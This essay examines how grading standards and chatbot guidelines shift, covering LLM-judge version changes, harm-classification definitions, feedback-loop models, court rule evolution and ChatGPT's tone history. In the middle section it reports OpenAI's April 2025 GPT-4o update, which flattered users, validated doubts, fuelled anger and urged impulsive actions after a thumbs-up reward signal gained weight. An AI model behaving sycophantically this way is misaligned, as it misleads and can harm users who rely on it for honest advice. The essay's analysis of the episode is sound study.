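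An LLM judge's scores can shift when developers replace it with a newer version, even if the rubric stays the same. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured this by having old and new versions of three models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The table gives the shifts in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the scores spread.

| Judge | Average shift | Change in the top 30% of proposals | Part of that change beyond ordinary noise |
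|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 SD stricter (may be zero) | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Most of the changes don't show up in the average scores. Gemma's average barely moved, but the new version was much stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it still wrote a different, relevant justification for each. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly restored the spread of scores. The last column adjusts for disagreement between repeated runs of the same judge, which accounted for most of Mistral's turnover.

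Changing the judge can also improve grading. The new Qwen and Gemma models were considerably better than their predecessors at distinguishing sound proposals from flawed ones. But a company that switches judges can't conclude from the new scores that its chatbot has got better or worse.

Zhang and Yang suggest that, before switching judges, a company have the old and new ones score a small set of cases of known quality, which takes about 200 calls. If the new judge can no longer tell good cases from bad, the company shouldn't use it. If it ranks the cases differently, old and new scores aren't comparable and the company has to rescore the old cases. A simple correction is enough only if every score has moved by a similar amount. The exact thresholds are Zhang and Yang's own convention, and they tried the procedure on only a few pairs of models.

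The judge's general instructions can also change the standard. To simulate a silent change of policy, *Who Drifted* (2026) kept the model and the rubric the same but told the judge to choose the lower score whenever two scores seemed to fit.

Conversely, the text of the criteria can change with little effect on the judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for medical conversations, which should have reversed the judge's verdicts, but did so in only 17% of cases in one set of tests and 32% in another. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not have been true opposites. For instance, an answer that gives no dose fails both "gives the right dose" and "gives the wrong dose". Still, an editor can't assume that a new sentence will affect a judge's verdicts.

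### Using disagreement to find ambiguous passages

Graders' standards can shift most where the written criteria are ambiguous. To find ambiguous passages, Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, have models from different companies apply the same document to the same conversations. When the grades differ, an AI agent traces the difference to a section and drafts a small edit. A person accepts, changes or rejects the edit, and the models then grade the test conversations again to check that it worked and caused no problems elsewhere.

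Berlin and Swanda of Cisco wrote a separate document for each category of harmful content. The one for harassment is over 300 lines long. Pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 conversations when they used one-paragraph definitions, while the strongest models disagreed on fewer than 3 when they used the long documents.

The first harassment document excluded political criticism of public figures. It missed 65% of the cases that human annotators labeled harassment, many of them requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. After a series of narrow edits, it missed 48%, and false alarms also fell slightly. This is more encouraging than Han and Kim's result, in which rewriting clauses did not bring judges detectably closer to experts. The results may differ because a person approved each of Berlin and Swanda's edits.

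The human labels weren't always a better guide than the text. The document on non-violent crime explicitly covered piracy, but three of four annotators didn't flag a request to download a copyrighted film for free. It isn't clear whether they had forgotten the rule or thought it was wrong. The editors should leave the text alone if the annotators forgot the rule, but may need to reconsider it if the annotators disagreed with it.

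The method can't detect a misreading that all the models share, and more text may not resolve some of the disagreements that remain. The three strongest models still disagreed 191 times on one set of conversations. In most of the cases that Berlin and Swanda checked by hand, each model cited a different provision of the same document, and choosing between the provisions depended on how suspicious to be of the user.

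### When a change of standard is learning

The EvalGen participants who began to accept answers with *mostly* proper nouns may have learned that an occasional slip does no harm, or they may have lowered the standard because the model kept failing it. Researchers could test this by showing them answers from a better model. If the participants went back to demanding proper nouns throughout, their standard had been following the model's performance.

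Philosophers call the result of the better kind of change reflective equilibrium. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman argued that we justify rules of reasoning and the inferences we accept by checking each against the other. If the two conflict, we give up whichever we are less willing to keep. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and introduced the term for the state in which a person's principles fit their considered judgments about cases, meaning those they make calmly and with no stake in the answer.

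The procedure suits a chatbot guideline well. Suppose the editors begin with "Acknowledge the user's feelings before giving advice." The question about the rebooking fee persuades them to limit the rule to users who seem upset. They then reread the reply that the user who failed a driving test called "cold," and decide that the four tips were fine and only the brusque first line was at fault. Thinking about the rule has changed their verdict on that reply. If they were testing edits against fixed reference judgments, they could change only the text of the rule.

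Critics object that a set of beliefs can be coherent and still wrong. In 1980 Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out that some people who believe a run of red makes black more likely at roulette also accept a general rule that supports this belief. Their rule and their judgments agree, but both are mistaken.

People who start with different convictions may end with different guidelines. One team of editors may be certain that a chatbot shouldn't imply it has feelings, and will give up "I'm so sorry" where it conflicts with that principle. Another may be certain that a grieving user deserves those words, and will make an exception to the principle. Each team can revise carefully until nothing in its guideline conflicts, and the guideline will then stop changing. Rawls left open whether everyone would reach the same reflective equilibrium.

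Rawls later widened the search to include rival principles and the arguments and facts that bear on them. The two teams could exchange guidelines, or find out whether users who get sympathy feel better or just scroll past it. This would probably reduce their disagreement, but they might still disagree about honesty after agreeing on every fact. A company with only one team of editors would not notice that another outcome was possible, so it may be worth having two teams start separately and comparing their verdicts on new cases.

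### Regrading old outputs

A company can find out how far its standard has moved by having people regrade old outputs blind. It takes, say, 200 replies from last year with their original verdicts and mixes them with recent ones. Today's graders don't see the dates or the original verdicts, and they don't know which version of the guideline is newer. One randomly chosen group grades the replies under the old text and another under the new. The results might look like this:

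| When graded | Text | Replies failed as "cold" |
|---|---|---|
| Last year | Old | 40 of 200 |
| Today | Old | 56 of 200 |
| Today | New | 64 of 200 |

Graders applying the old guideline now fail 16 more replies than graders did last year because their standards have changed. The edits to the guideline account for the other 8. Someone who compared only last year's verdicts with today's verdicts under the new guideline would have attributed all 24 additional failures to the edits.

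The company also has to allow for noise. Suppose 24 replies went from pass to fail under the old text and 8 went the other way. If flips in either direction were equally likely, the difference would typically be about √32, or 6, so a difference of 16 is unlikely to be chance. Graders who have spent months with the new guideline may also keep applying it when they grade under the old one, so the company should include some graders who have never used the new text.

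In *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), five LLM judges graded prejudice in 301 passages written by language models trained on pre-1918 Polish. The researchers then amended the criterion so that a passage no longer counted as "unclear" just because it was cut off, and ran the judges again, showing the amendment to only four of them. Those four cut their "unclear" verdicts from 101 to 27, while the fifth went from 3 to 9, so the amendment had its intended effect. But the share of passages called prejudiced depended far more on the judge than on the amendment. It ranged from 6% to 40% across judges, and no judge's share moved by more than 1.7 points between the runs.

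A variation can test whether graders become stricter when plainly cold replies are rare. Half the graders first work through a batch with many such replies, and the other half work through a batch with hardly any. Both groups then grade the same borderline replies. If the graders who saw hardly any cold replies fail more of the borderline ones, graders' standards depend on what they have just seen.

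Regrading shows how far the standard moved, but not whether it improved. To check for improvement, the company can take the replies whose verdicts changed and show both verdicts, unlabelled and in random order, to people who didn't grade them either time, since the current graders would tend to favour their own verdicts. If these new judges mostly prefer the newer verdicts and can explain why, the graders have probably learned something. If they are evenly split, there is no sign that the standard improved.

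## What happens when complaints pull in opposite directions

Some users find a chatbot cold in the same week that others find it fawning, so the editors would face conflicting complaints even if the graders' standards never changed. How strongly the editors react to each batch of complaints largely determines whether they settle on a version of the criteria or keep revising it back and forth. If they do settle, the version they choose depends on which side complains more readily.

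### A small model of warmth

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. A developer can set a chatbot's warmth anywhere from 0 to 10, and users' preferences are spread evenly over that range. Users complain if the setting is more than 3 points away from the one they prefer. After each batch of complaints, the editors change the setting by this amount:

change = step size × (share asking for more warmth − share asking for less)

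At a setting of 4, the 30% of users who prefer more than 7 ask for more warmth, and the 10% who prefer less than 1 ask for less. The net share asking for more is 20%, so with a step size of 8 the editors raise the setting by 1.6, to 5.6. For settings between 3 and 7, the net share equals 1 − setting/5. It is zero at 5, so the editors leave the setting unchanged there.

| Step size | Setting after each edit, starting from 4 | Result |
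|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.6, 4.64, 5.22, 4.87 | The swings shrink and the setting approaches 5 |
| 10 | 6, 4, 6, 4 | The swings stay the same size for ever |
| 12 | 6.4, 3.04, 7.74, 2.05, 7.99 | The swings grow until the setting alternates near 2 and 8 |

Between 3 and 7, each edit multiplies the distance from the balance point of 5 by 1 − step size/5. A step size of 5 would reach the balance point in one edit. The editors overshoot with any larger step, and at 10 or above the swings never die out. The swings come entirely from the editors' overreaction, because nobody's preference changes here, unlike in the earlier example of performative prediction, where users changed their requests in response to the bot.

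Editors with a step size of 12 would find it hard to notice their mistake because each edit seems to have unanimous support. About half of all users complain when the setting is near 2 or near 8, and everyone who complains wants more warmth at 2 and less at 8.

The editors also can't tell from the number of complaints whether they are getting closer to the middle, because 40% of users complain at any setting between 3 and 7. At the middle, 20% ask for more warmth and 20% for less, so a guideline can keep drawing many complaints after it has settled.

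Suppose users who want more warmth complain three times as readily as those who want less. Complaints then balance at a setting of 6 instead of 5. At 6, 30% of users find the bot much too warm and only 10% find it much too cold, but the editors receive equal numbers of complaints from each side. The setting is biased even though no one organised a campaign. In this model, it would stay just below 7 even if the users who want more warmth complained a hundred times as readily, because at 7 none of them is unhappy enough to complain.

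Real preferences probably cluster, and no chatbot has a warmth setting measured in points. But the model is a reason to look for two things in a real product's history: large changes that soon need correcting, and complaints that switch from one side to the other.

### The update that flattered users

ChatGPT has the best-documented history of this kind. In late April 2025, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users then talked to, and mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds". The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

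During training, OpenAI scores the model's replies on several reward signals and makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include correctness, safety, compliance with the Model Spec and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

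As an invented example, suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 7 points and a flattering one 4, while the thumbs signal gives them 5 and 9. If the thumbs signal makes up 15% of the total, the frank reply wins by 6.7 to 4.75, so a single change that moves 15% of the weight towards pleasing the user would look harmless. Three such changes bring that weight to 45%, and the flattering reply wins by 6.25 to 6.1.

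OpenAI's tests before the launch generally looked good, but none of them specifically measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than flattery. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable results. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

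OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI said in its initial explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. This would explain why users could approve of the model in the tests and object to it days later. If so, complaints that pull in opposite directions can come from the same person, who rewards flattery in individual replies and later complains about the pattern.

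OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. That gives the expert testers more say, but it also makes launch decisions depend more on their taste. We can't tell from the April episode how often testers object to an update that users would have been right to like.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

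Most of the dates here come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default for all logged-in users, added four optional personalities, including a sarcastic "Cynic" and a warm "Listener", and withdrew GPT-4o. Users "pushed back hard", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), and some had grown attached to the old model's people-pleasing style. By 12 August OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying users.

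Three days later OpenAI began making GPT-5 warmer, because users had found it too reserved and professional. The company added small touches such as "Good question" and "Great start", and said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the real solution was to let users customise ChatGPT's style much more, as BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025) reported.

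In November OpenAI released a warmer default model and more style presets. Its *GPT‑5.1* (2025) presented the change as a response to users who wanted an AI that was both smart and enjoyable to talk to. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) noted that users had "openly rebelled" when ChatGPT's personality changed. Complaints continued after GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, and eight days later OpenAI added separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* described the controls as welcome news for anyone who found the chatbot rude or sassy.

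The table below lists the main changes to the default tone. The last column is an interpretation of OpenAI's descriptions, since the company publishes no measurements of warmth.

| Date | Change | Apparent direction |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2025 | GPT-4o update | More flattering, unintentionally |
| 29 April 2025 | Previous GPT-4o restored | Less flattering |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o | More reserved |
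| 15 August 2025 | GPT-5 adjusted | Warmer |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Warmer |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational | Probably warmer |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant "more measured and grounded" | Probably cooler |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant: fewer caveats and dead ends | Unclear |
| 16 March 2026 | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" | Unclear |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant: more direct, fewer needless emojis | Perhaps cooler |
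| 28 May 2026 | More natural, fewer bullet points | Unclear |
| 24 June 2026 | Less templated, with "better restraint" | Unclear |

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. In a notice two weeks earlier, OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model the previous August after hearing from "a subset" of Plus and Pro subscribers who wanted more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The company said this feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that some business and education customers could use it inside custom chatbots until 3 April. The release notes up to the end of October record no second return.

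The 0.1% figure makes the group sound smaller than it was. OpenAI had reported 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.1% of that would be half a million people. Only subscribers could choose GPT-4o, so its share among them was higher. If one user in twenty subscribed, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

The figure also doesn't show that the protesters in August were a tiny minority. By January OpenAI had made its newer models warmer, and some people who had missed GPT-4o had presumably switched to them or left. Many who disliked GPT-5's tone may never have cared about GPT-4o itself. But a small, devoted group may still have moved the default for everyone, as in the model where the setting ends up at 6. We can't tell from OpenAI's published figures without a survey of users who didn't complain.

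### Is this oscillation?

The April 2025 rollback was a reversal, because OpenAI restored the earlier version. GPT-5's reserve may have been an overcorrection. After the rollback, OpenAI said it was changing its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and four months later users complained that GPT-5 was too reserved. OpenAI hasn't said that those changes caused the reserve, and GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways. Still, from April to August 2025, ChatGPT seems to have gone from too flattering to too reserved and partly back.

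Emojis are a smaller example, and anyone can count them. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would use them a bit more enthusiastically and asked users what they thought. Eight weeks later it reported that early testers had noticed fewer emojis.

The evidence that the oscillation continued in 2026 is much weaker. A reply can be both more conversational and more measured, so the January and February updates, released 19 days apart, need not be opposites. Altman called the February update "Not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). Later updates mostly dealt with other traits, such as teasers and bullet points. The record is equally consistent with swings that are getting smaller, as they do with a step size of 8, and with a company fixing unrelated faults one at a time.

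By October 2026 the emphasis was on frankness again. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report, said OpenAI was putting more weight on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when warranted. This could be the start of another swing, or an attempt to make ChatGPT franker without making it colder.

Complaints can't show whether the model's warmth is still changing. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users find the flattery as bad as ever, although the reporter's five tests suggested otherwise. In the warmth model, complaints from both sides are normal even after the setting has stopped moving. A proper test would give each version the same few hundred prompts, have one judge grade all the replies for warmth, and repeat the grading to measure how much the grades vary. There seems to be no published test of this kind covering the whole period.

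These changes happened largely outside the written criteria. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April update. The company announced no major revision of the Spec between February and September 2025, so the flattering update, the rollback, the reserved GPT-5 and its warmer version all appeared under essentially the same text. OpenAI changed the reward signals, the system prompt and the models. It expanded the Spec's guidance on default personality on 12 September, four weeks after making GPT-5 warmer.

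The thumbs ratings had in effect become an unwritten criterion that competed with the written one. Anyone who tracked only changes to the Spec would have missed the episode, so outside researchers who want to detect oscillation have to test the chatbot's replies as well as compare versions of the text.

Some apparent reversals are better described as delays. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, restored it after complaints and removed it again six months later. Its older voice feature, Standard Voice, followed a similar course. In August 2025 the company said it would retire the feature in 30 days, but in September it kept it because some users found it special. It now plans to end both Standard Voice and its successor, Advanced Voice, on 11 December 2026. According to OpenAI's *Примітки до релізу*, the Ukrainian edition of its release notes, almost everyone who talks to ChatGPT by voice now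 uses the newer GPT-Live. In both cases, complaints delayed the retirement without changing the company's intended direction, and OpenAI used some of the extra time to work on what users said they would miss.

### When every edit has majority support

Editors might try to avoid overreacting by accepting only edits that most users prefer to the current text. This works well on a single scale such as warmth. If all users prefer settings closer to their own ideal, the median user's ideal, which is 5 in the warmth model, beats every other setting in a two-way vote. But guidelines usually cover several traits, and majorities can then approve a series of edits that leads back to the original text.

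Suppose editors are choosing between three texts:

- **Brief:** "Answer in three lines, without small talk."
- **Warm:** "Open with sympathy, then answer briefly."
- **Full:** "Skip the sympathy and explain every step."

Three equally large groups of users rank them as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in a hurry | Brief | Warm | Full |
| Upset users | Warm | Full | Brief |
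| Students | Full | Brief | Warm |

All three rankings are reasonable. Users in a hurry care mostly about brevity. Upset users want attention, so they prefer a long explanation to a curt reply. Students want to understand the answer and regard sympathy as padding.

If the text is Brief, the upset users and the students will vote to replace it with Full. The users in a hurry and the upset users will then replace Full with Warm, and the users in a hurry and the students will replace Warm with Brief. After three edits, each with two-thirds support, the text is Brief again. This cycle can repeat forever, even though nobody has changed their mind or voted carelessly. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

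The edits in the earlier example of 200 graded replies had to stop because each text had a score and every accepted edit raised it. Majority votes don't give each text such a score. If a company tests every candidate against the current version and launches whichever one most users prefer, each new version could win by two to one without any overall progress.

The circle can even lead to a text that everyone likes less than the original. A fourth option might be Brief with a legal disclaimer at the end of each reply. All three groups would like this less than plain Brief, but the users in a hurry and the students would still prefer it to Warm. An editor who starts from Brief and proposes Full, then Warm, then the version with the disclaimer would win each vote by two to one.

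In 1976, the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, however far it is from what the voters want. His result assumes that policies differ along two or more continuous dimensions, that all voters prefer policies closer to their own ideal, and that no policy can survive a vote against every alternative. With two or more dimensions, a policy can survive every such vote only if the voters' ideals balance around it almost perfectly. Whoever decides the order of the proposals can therefore have great power over the result.

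McKelvey's theorem shows that such a path exists, but it doesn't show that editors will follow it. They consider a limited number of drafts, and most users may agree about the worst ones. If each voter in a large electorate ranks three options at random, a majority cycle occurs only about 9% of the time, and real preferences are usually less random. There seems to be no documented case of a majority cycle in a chatbot's guideline. The ChatGPT record doesn't show one, since OpenAI hasn't published how users would vote between its successive versions.

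Editors can check for a cycle by testing each new draft against discarded versions as well as the current one. If users prefer the new draft to the current version but prefer an old version to the new draft, the editors may be going in a circle. Editors who overshoot on warmth can correct this by settling on a middle setting that users prefer to both extremes, but in a majority cycle a compromise may lose to another version.

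### Smaller steps, waiting periods and user settings

Smaller steps prevent overshooting, but they also slow down necessary corrections. In the warmth model, a chatbot that starts at 9 with a step size of 2 needs five edits to get within half a point of the balance. If the editors revise the guideline monthly, the chatbot stays too effusive for most of that time. That delay may be tolerable for a matter of taste, but it would have been reckless in April 2025, when OpenAI's update had the chatbot urging people to act on impulse, among other faults. OpenAI was right to reverse the whole update at once.

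A developer that doesn't know the right step size can start with a large one and halve it whenever the balance of complaints changes sides. Under this rule, a setting that starts at 4 with a step size of 12 goes to 6.4, 4.72 and 4.89 instead of swinging ever more widely. But if users' tastes change after the steps have become tiny, the editors will take a long time to catch up.

Waiting periods help for a different reason. Editors who act too soon may be responding to complaints about a version they have already replaced. Suppose each edit in the model responds to complaints about the version before the current one. With a step size of 8, the setting would settle if the complaints were up to date, but with this delay it goes from 4 to 5.6, 7.2, 6.24, 2.88 and 0.9. The step size now has to be below 5, rather than below 10, to ensure that the setting settles.

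Waiting also shows which complaints fade as people get used to a change. OpenAI began making GPT-5 warmer only eight days after launch, so it had little time to learn how many users would have come to accept the original tone. If it had waited a month and complaints had fallen, some of the unhappiest users might have left rather than accepted the change.

OpenAI now generally keeps an old model available in ChatGPT for 90 days after releasing its successor, according to its release notes. This gives users time to adjust and lets the company see how many choose to switch. But the company has to keep running the old model, and people attached to a faulty version can go on using it. GPT-4o, a model known for pleasing people, stayed available to its admirers for six months after its return.

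To prevent majority cycles, editors can require more than a simple majority for each edit. In a cycle of three texts, no user with a consistent ranking can support all three edits, since that would mean preferring each text to itself. Each user therefore supports at most two, so at least one edit has the support of no more than two-thirds of users. Requiring more than two-thirds prevents every cycle of this length, though longer cycles need a higher threshold. The drawback is that just over a third of users can keep a poor text in force if they prefer it to the alternative.

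User settings reduce the need to agree on one text. In the warmth model, a single setting can keep at most 60% of users from complaining. Two presets, at 3 and 7, would put every user within 3 points of an acceptable option. Altman made essentially this argument, and user settings probably handle real differences in taste better than the other remedies.

But somebody has to maintain each setting. In September 2025 OpenAI let paying users choose how long GPT-5 should think before answering. On 10 January 2026 it reduced the thinking time for two of the options in GPT-5.2 because it had seen that users preferred faster replies, and accidentally reduced it for a third, "Extended", as well. It corrected that error on 4 February, although the setting's history makes the correction look like a reversal. OpenAI has also removed a setting entirely. In March 2026 it dropped the "Nerdy" style and moved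 the people who had chosen it to the default.

A warmth control can also let users choose a style that harms them. Someone with a growing delusion might choose the most agreeable style, so the developer still needs a rule against reinforcing false beliefs that applies at every setting. Users who want an uncritical companion will complain about that rule, and no preset can satisfy them.

Most people probably never open the settings menu, so the default still matters. The users who complain most readily are presumably also the most likely to find the warmth control. Once they have adjusted it, they have less reason to complain, and the editors learn less about the default. If the default settled at 6 when 5 would suit users better, it could stay there because fewer people would write in about it.

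## Long revision records from courts, a university and Facebook

ChatGPT's changes of tone span less than two years, which is too short to tell whether a quiet period will last. Some other written rules have much longer histories. American state courts spent 35 years revising one rule about building disputes, Stanford University has nearly a century of its regulations on file, and Facebook has been editing its rules on nudity and hate speech since the late 2000s. Disputes or complaints prompted many of the changes, but none of these records includes an independent standard for judging whether the rules improved.

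### Why lawsuits might weed out bad rules

In common-law countries, judges create much of the law by deciding disputes. An appeal court's ruling becomes a precedent, which lower courts must follow in later cases. A lawsuit is therefore a little like a user's complaint, and a new precedent is a little like an edit to the written criteria.

In 1977 Paul Rubin and George Priest argued that this process can improve the law even if judges aren't trying to. They reasoned that inefficient rules, which leave people worse off overall than some other rule would, cause bigger losses, so people have more reason to challenge them in court.

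Suppose there are only two possible rules, one good and one bad. Someone challenges the bad rule in 20% of the years it is in force and the good rule in 5%, and judges decide every challenge by tossing a coin. Each year, the bad rule then has a 10% chance of being replaced and the good rule a 2.5% chance. Over the long run, the good rule will be in force 10/12.5, or 80%, of the time, even though the judges decide at random. The law will still switch between the two rules about once every 25 years, and this would stop only if nobody ever challenged the good one.

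The argument assumes that the people a rule harms are the ones who sue. If a bad rule costs a million people a dollar each and earns one company half a million dollars, the company will fight to keep it and hardly anyone else will go to court. If the two challenge rates were swapped, the good rule would be in force only 20% of the time. Similarly, the people who complain about a chatbot may not be the ones its criteria harm.

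Judges also have opinions about what the law should be. *The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007) models judges who want to move the law towards their own preferences but find changing it burdensome. These judges can distinguish a precedent but not delete it. Distinguishing a precedent means accepting it while limiting the cases it covers, and making a new rule for the rest.

Editors could work this way on a chatbot's guideline that says "Open with sympathy." An editor who dislikes sympathy might add "unless the question is practical" and define "practical" far too broadly. A later editor with the opposite taste might narrow the definition. Both edits are biased, but the guideline now distinguishes practical questions from others, which it didn't do before. Gennaioli and Shleifer conclude that the law improves on average, because different judges' biases tend to cancel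 out while the distinctions they add make the rules more precise.

Average improvement is a much weaker result than convergence. In an earlier working paper, *The Evolution of Precedent*, the same two economists found that the law reaches efficient rules only under very special circumstances. Overruling, in which judges replace a precedent outright, did worse in *Overruling and the Instability of Law* (2007), leading to unstable rules that rarely converged on efficient ones. A judge who overrules a precedent discards what earlier courts learned from their cases, most of which would be kept if the judge distinguished the precedent instead.

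This is a reason to add exceptions to a guideline instead of starting again, but only if the exceptions reflect differences that matter.

### Thirty-five years of the economic loss rule

Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010), in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, tested whether judge-made law settles. They studied the economic loss rule. Under this rule, someone who has lost only money, with no injury or damage to other property, can't sue for negligence and has to rely on a contract or warranty. For example, if a builder installs your windows badly, you can't sue for negligence to recover the cost of reinstalling them, but you can sue for the damage to your sofa if rain leaks in and ruins it.

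They looked only at construction disputes. Building methods changed little between 1970 and 2005 and differ little from state to state, so any change in the rule probably came from the courts themselves. A database search returned 1,171 cases. After dropping irrelevant cases and splitting some into separate disputes, they had 461 appellate decisions, and they read them all. For each, they recorded the state, the date, the parties, any contract between them, the claims, and the main exception, if the court made one.

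They divided the exceptions into two classes. Nearly all states accept the generally recognised ones, such as fraud or damage to other property, while only some courts accept the "idiosyncratic" ones, such as a special duty that builders owe to homeowners. Every decision that relied on an idiosyncratic exception had a similar case in which a court had applied the rule. The courts applied the rule without exception in 63% of decisions, made a recognised exception in 25% and an idiosyncratic one in 12%.

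If the law was converging on a strict rule, all exceptions should have become rarer. If it was converging on a rule with a few standard exceptions, the idiosyncratic ones should have died out. For about 20 years, both the total number of exceptions and the number of idiosyncratic ones seemed to be falling. By the mid-1990s, idiosyncratic exceptions had fallen to about 10% of decisions. Then courts began making more idiosyncratic exceptions, and the total rose too. Niblett and colleagues remark that if they had written the paper ten years earlier, they would have reported that the law had converged.

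A few months of edits are therefore weak evidence of convergence. In the earlier example, where a developer's successive edits change 12%, 6% and 3% of verdicts, the next edit could still change 10%. The courts began moving away from the rule without any change in the building industry that would explain it.

The statistical evidence for the late rise is modest. The whole record contains only 57 decisions that relied on idiosyncratic exceptions, and the upward trend from 1995 to 2005 has a t-statistic of 1.83, just short of the usual threshold of about 2. It reaches 2.01 when 61 more decisions are included, in which a court accepted such an exception in principle but found that the facts didn't fit it. The turning point was also chosen by looking at the data, which makes any trend on either side of it look a bit stronger than it is. The record is therefore better evidence that the law hadn't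 settled by 2005 than that it was becoming less consistent.

The differences between states are harder to dismiss. California's courts made exceptions in 53% of their decisions, Florida's in 40%, Illinois's in 32% and New York's in 16%. Exceptions became less common in California and more common in the other three. Builders in Colorado owe homeowners a duty that builders in neighbouring Utah don't. Niblett and colleagues tried to explain the differences by region, economic growth, the way states choose their judges, and the judges' politics, but none of these explained them.

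The order of the cases may explain the disagreement. *A Theory of Rule Development*, by Ellison and Holden, describes someone who can't state the ideal rule in full and has to build one from examples that have already occurred. Rules made this way are path-dependent. A court whose first dispute involves a bankrupt builder and a sympathetic family may start with a broad exception, while a neighboring court that begins with two large companies may start with a strict rule. The states come close to an experiment in which separate teams of editors revise the same guideline, and after 35 years their courts still disagreed.

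Experience seems to have helped a little. States with more of these cases made fewer idiosyncratic exceptions, and in states with more than ten decisions, the first ten decisions were each more likely to contain one than later ones were. But 76% of the post-1997 decisions that relied on idiosyncratic exceptions came from states with ten or more cases, so inexperience can't be the main reason for the late rise.

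### What moved the judges

As courts threw out more negligence claims, plaintiffs made fewer of them and more claims of fraud and negligent misrepresentation, which were more likely to survive. This shift explains part of the rise in recognised exceptions. It doesn't explain the idiosyncratic exceptions, because those were mostly old arguments that other courts had already rejected.

Users could do the same to a content policy or a chatbot's guideline. If a platform ignores reports of rudeness but acts on reports of harassment, people will start reporting rudeness as harassment. The editors may then mistake these reports for a rise in harassment and tighten the wrong rule.

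Sympathy may also have played a part. When a weaker plaintiff, such as a homeowner, sued a stronger defendant, courts made idiosyncratic exceptions in about 18% of cases, compared with 7% when both sides were strong. But the rate was also 18% when a strong plaintiff sued a weak defendant, which sympathy for the plaintiff can't explain. That figure rests on only six exceptions in 34 cases. Courts also made these exceptions more often for plaintiffs without a written contract (15%) than for those with one (9%).

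In 1986 the US Supreme Court strongly endorsed the economic loss rule in a case about ships' turbines. State courts didn't have to follow it. State court decisions that cited the case denied the plaintiff's claim 76% of the time, compared with 63% for later decisions that didn't cite it. The difference may mean that the Supreme Court persuaded some judges, or that judges who had already decided against the plaintiff cited the case to justify their decision. Niblett and colleagues found no sign that the ruling sped up convergence, and citations of it became less common after the early 1990s.

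Posner had little reason to want to find that the rule failed to settle, because he had argued in the 1970s that judge-made law tends towards efficiency and, as a judge, had applied the economic loss rule strictly. But the failure to settle may not mean that the courts were doing badly. The paper's standard of a good rule is open to dispute, and someone who thinks that homeowners can't realistically negotiate with builders may see the exceptions as progress. *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, the paper's 2008 version, also concedes that a rule that never settles isn't necessarily inefficient, because new disputes bring new facts and judges may keep learning from them.

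That defence is hard to accept because the judges, if they were learning, weren't all learning the same thing. The courts that made idiosyncratic exceptions disagreed with other courts about very similar facts, and their own judges dissented in 19% of these decisions, compared with 9% when the exception was a recognised one.

### A university's rulebook

A university is more like an AI developer than a court is, because it can decide which rules to write, while a court has to answer whatever disputes people bring. In *The Dynamics of Rules* (2000), James March, Martin Schulz and Xueguang Zhou traced Stanford's written rules from its founding in 1891 to 1987. The rules covered subjects such as the student honour code, the appointment and tenure of professors, accounting and purchasing, according to a 2002 review also titled *The Dynamics of Rules*.

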